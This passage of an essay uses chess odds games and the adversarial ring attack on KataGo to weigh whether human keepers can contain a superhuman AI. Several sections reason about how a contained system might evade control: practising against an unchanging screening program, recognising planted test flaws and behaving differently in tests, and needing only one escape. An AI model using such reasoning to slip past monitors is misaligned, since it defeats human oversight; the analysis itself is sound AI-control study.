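The main argument on the other side is that uncertainty limits what anyone can do with intelligence. Predicting the weather a year ahead would take such precise data that a brilliant forecaster would do little better than an ordinary one. It might even be easier to control the weather than to predict it. Plans also have to work despite errors, and how precise a plan can be depends on the resources and fine control of whoever carries it out. The reader who made this argument concluded that intelligence helps on average over a long time but may not decide a single contest. Another reader added that returns diminish because people tend to find the most valuable ideas first.

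A critic of the weather example replied that a more capable forecaster could still do much better over two days. Both the example and the reply could be right, because the ceiling on performance differs by task. It may be low for forecasting next year's weather and high for finding flaws in software. The ceilings that matter for containment are those on tasks that could lead to an escape.

The number of attempts also matters. If greater ability gives one side a 51% chance of winning each round, that side has little advantage in a single round, but over 10,000 independent rounds it wins the majority about 98% of the time. A contained system may have many attempts and need only one to succeed, so even a low chance per attempt could add up to a high chance of escape.

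### An Elo gap between humans and a superintelligence

Nobody has rated humans and a superintelligence in a shared game, so any Elo gap between them would need some other basis.

One possibility is to have people play against one AI system, that system play against a stronger one, and so on, and then add up the gaps. Six steps of 400 points come to 2,400, nearly the gap between titotal and Stockfish 14. But the sum is reliable only if every step uses the same game and there are no cycles. Errors also accumulate. If each of the six gaps were 50 points too large, the total would be 300 points too large, enough to change the odds by a factor of more than five.

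Another option is a rating meant to measure general ability. Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They acknowledge that these ratings are imperfect and may partly reflect what people like rather than intelligence. If one model were superintelligent, voters who could not tell its brilliant answers from the other model's good ones would rate the two alike, and the measured gap would be too small.

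An Elo rating for escape would require many attempts, some successful and some not. Researchers can run these in simulations, with separate ratings for the keeper and the contained system, but a real escape by a superhuman AI might happen only once. Anyone who claims that such an AI would be 1,000 Elo points above its keepers should be able to name the game, its rules, its time limit and what counts as a draw, and the keepers would have to score about one point in 317 attempts at it.

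## How large a head start cancels a gap in skill?

In 2023 titotal, who was rated about 1100, tested Robert Miles's claim about superior opponents by playing Stockfish 14 with different pieces removed from Stockfish's side, to see which handicaps made the game winnable. Stockfish played on the strongest Lichess setting, which gives it a second per move.

Stockfish lost nine out of ten games without its queen and two out of four without its two bishops. Removing a rook made much less difference, as titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one and needed roughly 30 more to win. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

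titotal's approach was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so Stockfish without its queen starts with 30 points against 39. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 18 against 27. titotal's lead has then grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has few pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook was harder to use because rooks tend to come into play late. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on level terms, and most of the lead had gone by the time the rook could move freely.

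titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence cannot overcome. Someone who thinks a superintelligent AI would find the perfect plan, whatever forces humanity had, could argue in the same way that Stockfish must win without its queen, and it didn't. titotal conceded that the games say very little about what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with a real AI.

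The general conclusion still holds, because even a perfect player can't win with only a king. But the numbers are for one program, Stockfish, playing without its queen, which its developers had not built it to do.

### Leela without a knight, a rook or a queen

Around the start of 2024, the Leela project began putting on Lichess versions of its engine that start without one or more pieces. The first versions used Leela's ordinary neural networks, which evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a setting called contempt, which adjusts the engine's play for a weaker opponent.

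In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara comfortably beat the version of Leela Chess Zero that starts without a knight. The developers then trained a network specially for odds games, and in December Leela beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara. In the games played at 3+2 (three minutes per player plus two seconds for each move), Leela scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

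That comparison rests on samples of only six and ten games, but another match suggests the same conclusion. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela with a specialised network won 14 of 18 knight-odds games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost two. Komodo Dragon, the engine with the best previous record against grandmasters, had won three of 21 games and lost ten.

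Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of blitz (fast chess), planned to play three games against the chess engine Leela at knight odds. He won the first, lost the next two and kept playing in the hope of a second win, but finished the 16 games with one win, two draws and 13 losses (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Nakamura later played the rook-odds version and was surprised to lose that match too (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He drew a match at queen odds, played at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz.

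Leela does worse when its opponents have time to think. In January 2025 it played eight knight-odds games against Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion rated 2473. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela took a second or two per move. He won two games, lost one and drew five (Kaufman, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Around the same time, the world number two, Fabiano Caruana, drew one game and lost eight with three minutes per game plus two seconds a move.

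The largest slow test brought 19 strong players to a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* explains that the organisers offered prize money for wins and draws so that people would play seriously, and that the setting ruled out cheating. Leela played 31 of the games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166, although many were juniors who were probably better than their ratings. Leela's performance rating, the rating at which the Elo formula would have predicted its score, was 2321. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

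In March 2026 Kaufman, who runs the odds programs, offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, mostly at three minutes per player. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters (the title just below grandmaster) played more than 400 games at the new limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize, and even he lost more games than he won on his first day. Kaufman next offered a challenge at two-knight odds, which he considers a slightly larger handicap.

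| Opponent | Date | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | March 2024 | knight | mostly 3+2 | 10 | 30% |
| Lenderman | 2024 | knight | 15+10 | 18 | 83% |
| Liang | December 2024 | knight | mostly 3+2 | 14 | 68% |
| Benjamin | January 2025 | knight | 60+30 | 8 | 44% |
| Caruana | January 2025 | knight | 3+2 | 9 | 94% |
| Nakamura | May 2025 | knight | 3+2 | 16 | 88% |
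| Nakamura | mid-2025 | rook | 3+2 | 14 | 68% |
| Grandmasters in the top 50 | from February 2025 | rook | mostly 3+2 | 59 | 75% |
| Jerusalem players | November 2025 | rook | 90+30 | 31 | 71% |
| Xiong | March 2026 | queen for knight | 3+1 | 34 | 41% |

After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated that a person would need a FIDE rating of about 2400 to break even in a slow game at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. His March 2025 estimates for fast games (5+3) were much higher, with Lichess blitz ratings of about 2550 needed for queen odds, 3050 for rook odds and 3200 for knight odds. Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating at the time was 3131.

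These results also change the answer for titotal. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* rates the queen-odds version at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. titotal had a Lichess rating of 1600 for rapid games, which are slower than blitz. The Elo formula gives a 1600 player an expected score of 9% against an opponent rated 2000, whereas titotal scored 90% against Stockfish. The 9% figure is rough, partly because Leela does relatively worse against weaker opponents, but it is low enough that titotal would still be expected to lose to Leela.

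Much of the data on ordinary players comes from games that people chose to play online. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs results for a version of Leela that can start with up to three or four pieces missing, broken down by the human's rating and the time limit. The author tends to win more often than the graphs predict, and guesses that several effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. People stop or move to a smaller handicap once they start winning consistently, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela moves quickly, which tempts people to hurry. The games are unrated and a rematch is always available, so people may also resign early. One user played more than a thousand games, enough to cause a visible spike in one of the graphs. The Jerusalem tournament, with prizes and a fixed number of games, avoids most of these problems.

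### Why an engine should expect mistakes

An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. When it is missing a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so it chooses between lost positions by criteria that matter little against a person.

Suppose an engine that is behind can either trade pieces or start a complicated attack. After the trade, the human wins 95% of the time. The attack has one correct reply, which leaves the engine further behind, but the human finds it only 70% of the time and loses otherwise. An engine designed to assume the correct reply will trade and win 5% of its games, while one designed to allow for human mistakes will attack and win 30%.

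The grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes odds chess in similar terms. He says the side giving odds needs to create and maintain tension more than to find the best moves, and often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing a couple more pawns.

The contempt setting was the first attempt to make Leela play this way. Its benefits were limited because the networks had little training on positions with missing pieces. They evaluated some positions as though missing bishops were still on the board, and did not account for the pawn weaknesses that the bishops' absence caused. Leela played worse as the developers removed more pieces.

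The developers then trained networks on odds games. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they started from an existing strong network and generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each new one. In these games, Leela started with a piece missing and played against a network that imitates human players. The developer Kolby McGowan adds in Kaufman's thread that the two sides never swapped colours. The new network therefore learned how to play at a disadvantage with one colour and how people respond with the other. This helps it find moves that people are likely to miss.

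Searching ahead can make Leela less likely to set traps. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position, or node, at a time. The usual method gives more visits to the moves that have scored well so far, for both players. When Leela considers a trap, the search first explores several replies, including the mistake that would fall into it. As the search continues, it finds the correct reply and spends more of its visits there. The trap's average score drops until it scores no better than any other losing move, even though a person might still fall for it.

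Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a way to keep the human's limitations in the search. Leela's own moves go through the usual search. At each position where the opponent is to move, the usual search runs for N visits and then the proportions freeze. From then on, the chance of exploring reply *a* is

P(a) = n(a) / N,

where n(a) is the number of the first N visits that went to that reply. If N is 10 and the mistake received three of those visits, the search will keep exploring the mistake 30% of the time, even after deeper analysis shows how bad it is. Leela can therefore look further ahead for itself while continuing to assume that its opponent can't.

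Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, increasing the search from 800 nodes to 20,000 made Leela play worse, so the developers had capped it at about 800 nodes for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. With search-contempt, the same increase raised the win rate from 58% to 82%. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points to Leela's performance against people online.

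An engine set up to expect mistakes plays worse when its opponent doesn't make them. Joshi also ran standard chess games in which two copies of Leela each froze the other's replies. As N got smaller, both sides played more moves that were tricky but unsound, and the quality of play fell. McGowan says newer odds versions use part of the search for ordinary analysis to avoid such blunders. He adds that a long enough search still "refutes itself" and stops looking for tricks.

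### Competence and thinking time

An extra piece is worth more to a player who knows how to use it. When titotal was a child, titotal's father could give up a queen and still win their games, although the father was far weaker than Stockfish. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of the rating gap that a knight offsets at different levels. Kaufman, rated about 2400, would expect an even game at knight odds against a student rated 1800, a gap of 600 points. An 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400 (a gap of 400 points), a 1400 to an 1100 (300), and an 1100 to a 900 (200). Between average eight-year-olds, Kaufman thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 points, because either child may give away a piece at any moment.

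In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, which uses Stockfish to judge how good a player's moves were. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. Part of this difference is expected, because the extra rook should win with correct play, so anyone who failed to win must have made mistakes that lowered their score. Still, the margin for error was small, and most players failed to stay within it even with 90 minutes on the clock and an extra rook.

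Graham Laight, a regular on the same chess forum, argues that the odds programs cannot win, or even draw, without a human blunder. That is right in theory, but a loss doesn't require one obvious blunder. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, says that people often lose through a series of small errors, or make a large one only after using up most of their time under pressure. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares the experience to "playing chess while tired".

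More thinking time has a similar effect to more skill. Kaufman compared the rook-odds results in Jerusalem, where Leela's performance rating was 2321, with its blitz games against top-50 grandmasters, where its performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher. Leela moved quickly in both sets of games, so the extra time in Jerusalem went almost entirely to the humans.

The 600-point figure is uncertain because it compares elite grandmasters playing casual games online with club players and juniors competing for prizes. Leela also performed better against the stronger players in Jerusalem, with a performance rating of 2417 against those with titles. That reduces the gap to about 490 points, close to the 500 that Kaufman considers normal for chess without odds. He also estimates that tripling a player's time is worth about 200 points. Over 60 moves, a player has five minutes in total at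 3+2 and two hours at 90+30. That is 24 times as long, or almost three triplings, which would be worth roughly 580 points. The agreement is encouraging, although both estimates come from Kaufman.

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that blitz results prove nothing because players too easily make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. He also thinks a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour. If so, blitz games still show how a handicap works for a weaker opponent.

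Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the player giving odds. Anyone who can beat Leela in a slow game at a given handicap would therefore be evenly matched with it at some faster time limit.

The people containing an AI may be short of time. Staff who have to approve several hundred of its actions an hour are in a similar position to blitz players. A team with a week to examine one design is closer to the players in Jerusalem, and the same safeguards will help that team more. But Leela also won most of its games there while spending very little time on each move. A reader of titotal's essay expects an AI to think so much faster than people that they would be like plants to it. Slowing down helps the people containing an AI only if the AI cannot use the extra time equally well.

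### Knowing the opponent

The odds networks learned both how to play with missing pieces and how people go wrong, so Navara's and Liang's matches don't show how much each contributed. Joshi's experiment isolates the effect of modelling the opponent, because it changed only the search. At 800 nodes, allowing for the opponent's limited foresight raised the win rate from 35% to 58% with similar computing power, so a better picture of the opponent is valuable on its own.

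Some of the improvement comes from sound technique that would work against anyone. When another forum member suggested that Leela's tricky style would probably fail against other engines, Kaufman disagreed, arguing that the side with fewer pieces should avoid even trades against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He expects the odds versions to do better than normal engines against traditional programs too, by a smaller but clear margin.

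Leela's model of its opponent is still crude. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* thinks the human-like networks used in training have no information about how much time is left. They also represent players in general, not the particular opponent. The author suggests that Leela could study someone's past games and predict their mistakes. An AI that had worked with the same few employees for a year would have similar information about them.

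People can also learn how Leela plays. Xiong credited his success partly to the many bullet games he had played against the queen-odds version. The grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before winning one. ArnieChipmunk, a strong amateur who writes on Lichess, needed almost 100 attempts to beat Leela at rook odds. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, the same writer describes beating the knight-odds version with a 250-year-old opening line.

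Some players look for positions in which Leela's skill matters less. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report on Benjamin's match, says that he won his first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a long-standing weakness of chess engines. He couldn't reach such positions in the next two games, and Leela drew both.

Pablo Restrepo, whose Lichess rating is about 2080, took this approach further at rook odds. He locked up the pawns and, in one game, spent most of the last hundred moves shuffling his king between two squares until the game was drawn. He drew five of 14 games by this or similar means and lost the other nine. Leela's settings make draws easier, because it generally accepts repeated moves when it is still far behind. Restrepo's nine losses show that aiming for a draw is not safe, even for a keeper who would be content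 with one.

All these players could lose without serious harm while they looked for a weakness, and Leela didn't adapt to what they learned. A keeper may have neither advantage. But the contained system may get less practice than Leela did. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a list of disadvantages that supporters of AI control expect an untrustworthy AI to have. (AI control means using safety measures that are supposed to work even if the AI is trying to defeat them.) Such an AI would know less about the countermeasures than the people testing them, it would have few chances to practise, and getting caught could leave it worse off.

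Leela had hundreds of thousands of practice games with its exact handicap. An AI that has to defeat unfamiliar safeguards on its first attempt might be closer to Stockfish playing without its queen. But one reader of titotal's essay points out that an AI has absorbed a vast amount of human knowledge. If that includes how its keepers think and how their safeguards work, the AI may need less practice.

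### Are safeguards like an extra queen?

In 2025 a reader of a post by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed that AI safeguards might be like extra pieces in chess. The reader could beat Stockfish when it played without its queen, and suggested that people might reliably beat a rogue superintelligence if they had interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and checks that look only at its behaviour.

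Nanda was pessimistic about making any safeguard reliable against a superintelligence, because it is so hard to reason about how a far smarter system might evade human plans. He suggested that Stockfish loses at queen odds because it learned to play normal chess and adapts poorly to unusual versions. In his view, a superintelligence would learn in the real world, where interpretability and other safeguards exist, and could reason about new obstacles. Another reader doubted his explanation of the queen-odds losses because Stockfish relies heavily on search, and Nanda acknowledged that he wasn't very familiar with the program.

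The Leela results support part of Nanda's explanation, since ordinary networks did misjudge positions with missing bishops. But Joshi's experiment suggests that expecting perfect replies was also a large part of the problem, and adding more ordinary search made that part worse. Both explanations imply that a keeper's handicap that works against an unprepared opponent may fail against one that has prepared for it.

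The first reader guessed that people would still reliably beat an engine at queen odds even if someone spent trillions of dollars training it. Another participant pointed out that a Leela trained for queen odds already existed, and asked whether the reader could beat it. The reader admitted that they might not be able to, but said that top players could, and offered to bet on beating a god at queen-and-knight odds. The other participant replied that everyone agrees a human can beat a god in a sufficiently unbalanced game, but that this isn't very useful because it is hard to judge how unbalanced the game has to be. The participant offered to bet $20 that the reader couldn't win more than six out of ten games against Leela at those odds.

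The first reader's guess about queen odds is right for some players and time limits. Kaufman, who is 78, says he generally loses to the queen-odds version at blitz and wins at slower speeds. But with one minute per player, the queen-odds version won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000.

The comparison is difficult for a keeper mainly because a safeguard's value can change while the safeguard stays the same. A queen still counts for nine points, as it did in 2023, but an extra queen no longer protects someone of titotal's strength from the best available opponent. A long list of safeguards could be similarly misleading if the keeper had tested them only against systems that weren't trained to get past them. A better test would use a system trained against those particular safeguards and give their operators no more time than they will have in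 practice. Another reader in Nanda's thread noted that a superintelligence might also cheat.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* does not treat containment as hopeless, at least for AIs near human level, and mostly agrees with supporters of AI control about how likely such systems are to escape. It disagrees with them about whether people could get useful alignment research out of these systems, because telling good research from research that merely looks good takes a great deal of human work. It predicts that when the AI fails to solve the problem, people will keep making it cleverer and giving it more tools, even as it looks increasingly able to escape, which in chess terms means giving pieces back to the stronger player.

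A commenter who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess played against Leela, which started without its bishops and knights. After several losses and a stalemate, the commenter won in about 40 minutes of play by avoiding mistakes, trading pieces and giving up some material to keep the position simple. Leela's superhuman search was much less useful with so few possible moves. By the endgame, the commenter could check every move Leela might make and confirm that none was dangerous.

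## Can a weak player beat a superhuman one?

The people who beat Leela at odds started with extra material. In Go, a program that plays like a beginner has beaten a superhuman program from an empty board, winning 973 of 1,000 games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues built it to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and describe how in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

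In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point that only its stones surround. White gets a few extra points as compensation for moving second.

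Like Leela, KataGo combines a neural network with search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman once it searches more than about 128 positions per move. It searched 4,096 positions per move in the 1,000 games.

### How the attacker learned

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, while the attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. Before each move, the attacker searched ahead and ran KataGo's network on each position it reached where it was KataGo's turn, to see what move the network would suggest. The attacker had no access to the network's weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass.

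The attacker started with a random network, which would have lost every game to the full-strength KataGo, so it first trained against an early, weak version. Once the attacker was winning more than half its games (later three quarters), it moved on to a newer version or one that searched more deeply.

The first weakness the attacker found was almost a technicality. Without search, KataGo would pass while some of the attacker's stones were still inside its territory. Human players would agree that those stones were doomed and remove them, but the computer rules left them on the board, so KataGo scored nothing for the area around them. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way. In reply to people who thought KataGo was just following human custom, Wang and colleagues say that they had switched off the features that make it do so, and that KataGo had trained under the same rules.

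The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the attacker lost all 1,600 test games. Training a new attacker against the patched program took about 2,200 days of graphics processor time. The new attacker played about a million games in training, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played in its own. This attacker won the 973 games against KataGo without the patch.

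### A ring of stones

The new attack makes KataGo misjudge a loop of its own stones. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a loop. The attacker then gradually surrounds the loop. KataGo could save the loop by capturing some of the stones around or inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker can capture the whole loop, which usually decides the game.

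A Go expert on the team analysed one such game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker started building the inside group at move 20 and began closing in at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In these games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can remain high for many moves after the position is lost.

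David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network computes how safe a group is by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information can keep circulating, so the network may count the same liberties several times.

Searching more deeply helps, but not reliably. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. The researchers also retested ten positions in which KataGo had been winning but played a losing move after searching 1,600 positions. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost while searching a million, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

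The attacker is otherwise bad at Go. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. KataGo would easily beat the novice, so no single rating scale can represent these results.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (a Go program, not the chess engine) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and must therefore have predicted many of them wrongly.

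Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then did much better, playing without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the program head starts of three, five and nine stones. A human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

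Pelrine had learned a general strategy rather than particular moves, which is probably why it transferred so well. He is not a beginner, but even top professionals normally lose to these programs. The results show at least one large exception to premise 1 of the chess argument, that a much stronger player almost always wins.

### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against the retrained program when the program used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained versions, and it won 188 of 400 games. It still used rings, but in a different part of the board.

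*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The other was to train a program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that most Go programs use. Wu had suggested that the flaw might arise because convolutional networks build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

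Each program in the table faced an attacker trained against it. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built from, with the computing that went into the program.

| Program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | At 65,536 | Attacker's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
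| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the first attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The figure here is lower because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more compute. The vision transformer's attacker used a larger share only because its target had trained for a relatively short time.

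The transformer misjudged rings just as badly. In one position that Black was winning, it gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 2%. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two kinds of network and reduces the attack's success rate from an average of about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable.

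They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it won much less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

Wu explains why retraining hasn't removed the flaw in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these experiments. Rings vary in size, how many liberties they have, whether the group inside is alive, and many other ways. They are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it sees too few to learn all the variations. The variations look much alike to a person, and anyone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the rest. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with an especially large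 ring on the third attempt, although another variant took more than 20 attempts.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and it is unclear whether current versions of KataGo still have the flaw. Finding such flaws may be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes a method called MADRID that looks for situations where a game-playing program does badly, without training an attacker.

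### Is there a similar attack in chess?

No comparable attack on Stockfish or the Leela odds programs is publicly known. The players who found ways to beat or draw with Leela all had a head start. One person who had played the queen-odds version many times reported trying various strategies, mostly forcing trades, and said nothing worked except luck.

Chess engines make mistakes that look a little like KataGo's. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests in which researchers gave engines pairs of positions that should have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. Stockfish and Leela sometimes evaluated the two positions differently. A later study found that Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched more deeply.

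To win by exploiting a wrong evaluation, the attacker has to steer the game into the misjudged position, and the engine's search has to miss the mistake until it is too late. KataGo's gift of two stones goes wrong within two or three moves, so a deeper search usually catches it. A ring of stones may be doomed many moves before its capture, which makes the danger much harder to find.

The lack of a known attack on Stockfish is only weak evidence that none exists. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings of stones before they trained a program to search for weaknesses.

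### Practising against a frozen copy

The attacker could lose any number of training games without penalty, while KataGo learned nothing from them. The attacker also benefited from access to KataGo's responses. In an experiment with the passing trick, when KataGo searched eight positions per move, the attacker won 15% of games if it modeled KataGo as playing without search, and 88% if it simulated KataGo's search. Even with the simulation, the attacker won only 8% of games once KataGo searched 16 positions.

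The people containing an AI system can have the same advantages over it. They can copy the system, put it in the same situation thousands of times with small changes, and wipe its memory after each run. For example, they might plant a fake flaw in the sandbox to see what leads the system to exploit it and which safeguards catch the attempt. They can also read the system's weights, which the Go attacker could not do.

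Much of this advantage would disappear if the system could learn between tests. Retraining made KataGo immune to the original attacker. Over the nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the attacker's. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, but their attackers always trained last, against a program that had stopped learning.

A system with fixed weights could still get round the tests if it kept notes from earlier sessions, because it might recognise a trap it had seen before. It might also recognise a test without remembering earlier ones. KataGo plays to win in both practice and real games, but a contained system trying to get out would have a reason to ignore the fake flaw and wait for a real one. The keeper would then be practising against behaviour that the system shows only in tests. The drop from 88% to 15% shows how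 much an attacker can lose by misjudging how its opponent will play.

### The keeper's blind spots

The contained system may also be able to practise against the keeper. If the screening program never changes, and the contained system can tell which of its answers get through and can remember or learn from the results, every answer gives it practice. It may not need access to the real screening program. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on a public program and then use it on a private one. Their attacker won only 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, but at that rate 20 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

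Adding a second screening program may help less than expected. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo came from separate projects but had similar designs and training, and all misjudged rings of stones. A screening program's confidence is not much reassurance either, because KataGo calculated a high chance of winning games it was about to lose.

People and programs have different blind spots. Leela's odds games show how well a machine can exploit human mistakes, but an amateur watching KataGo could have saved its ring of stones. A keeper that combines people and programs should therefore be harder to fool than either alone, as long as the people know when to overrule the program. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if no person of ordinary skill could consistently do better by taking over at some point. Their definition assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses that point, but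 a keeper has no such observer.

The Go results support both readings, but the keeper's job is closer to KataGo's than to the attacker's. The attacker needed only one weakness that KataGo could not correct in time, and a contained system needs only one way out. Finding a weakness in the contained system would help the keeper less, because KataGo lost the whole game when it lost the ring, while an AI that falls for one trap may still escape another way.

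The attacker also needed to fail a huge number of times without penalty. If staff notice a failed escape attempt, they can shut the contained system down or change their defences, so it may get very few tries. But if they keep the same screening program for months and never investigate the answers it blocks, the system could get much of the practice that Wang and colleagues gave their attacker.

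## What changes when the keeper sets the rules?

In the odds games and the attacks on KataGo, the two sides still took turns, saw the same position and played until the game ended. A keeper can change all three rules. The table compares chess with containment and shows which side each difference favours.

| Feature | Chess | Containment | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | The rules fix it and give both sides equal forces | The keeper builds the sandbox before the system runs | The keeper, unless the sandbox has an unknown flaw |
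| Permitted moves | A short, complete list | The keeper chooses the tools and channels, but may not know everything they can do | The keeper, as far as the list is complete |
| Who sees what | Both players see the whole board | The keeper can record every action and hide the safeguards, but can't see what the system intends | Either side |
| Who can pause or restart | Neither player | The keeper, at any time | The keeper, until something irreversible happens |
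| What counts as winning | Checkmate, which both players recognise | The system wins by getting out or causing serious harm, perhaps unnoticed | The system |
| Whether a draw is enough | A draw is worth half a point | The keeper only has to prevent an escape, but also wants useful work | The keeper, if it can accept less work |
| How often the game is played | A set number of games, and a loss costs one point | For as long as the system runs, and one loss may be final | The system |

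The last row can outweigh several of the others. Suppose a keeper has a 99.9% chance of getting through each day without an escape, independently of other days. A chess player who scored 99.9% against an opponent would be about 1,200 Elo points stronger. But the keeper's chance of getting through a year without an escape is 0.999^365, or about 69%.

Being able to restart helps a weaker player a lot. *Playing Chess With the Devil* quotes the mathematician Charles Fefferman, who compared proving theorems to playing chess against a devil. The devil is far stronger, but only the human may take back moves, as many as they like. The human keeps losing until a new move forces the devil to change its plan, which gives the human a first clue. A keeper can similarly restore the system from a saved copy, which also allows the kind of practice that helped the Go attacker. But restoring the sandbox won't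 recall an email already sent or make an employee forget what they have read.

The row on information is harder to judge. In a form of chess where White sees only White's own pieces and Black's pawns, while Black sees everything, Black would have an enormous advantage. A keeper who records everything and reveals nothing about the safeguards seems to be in Black's position. But the system knows whether it is trying to escape, and the keeper has to work this out from records that may be too long or too technical for anyone to follow.

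### Counting to 21

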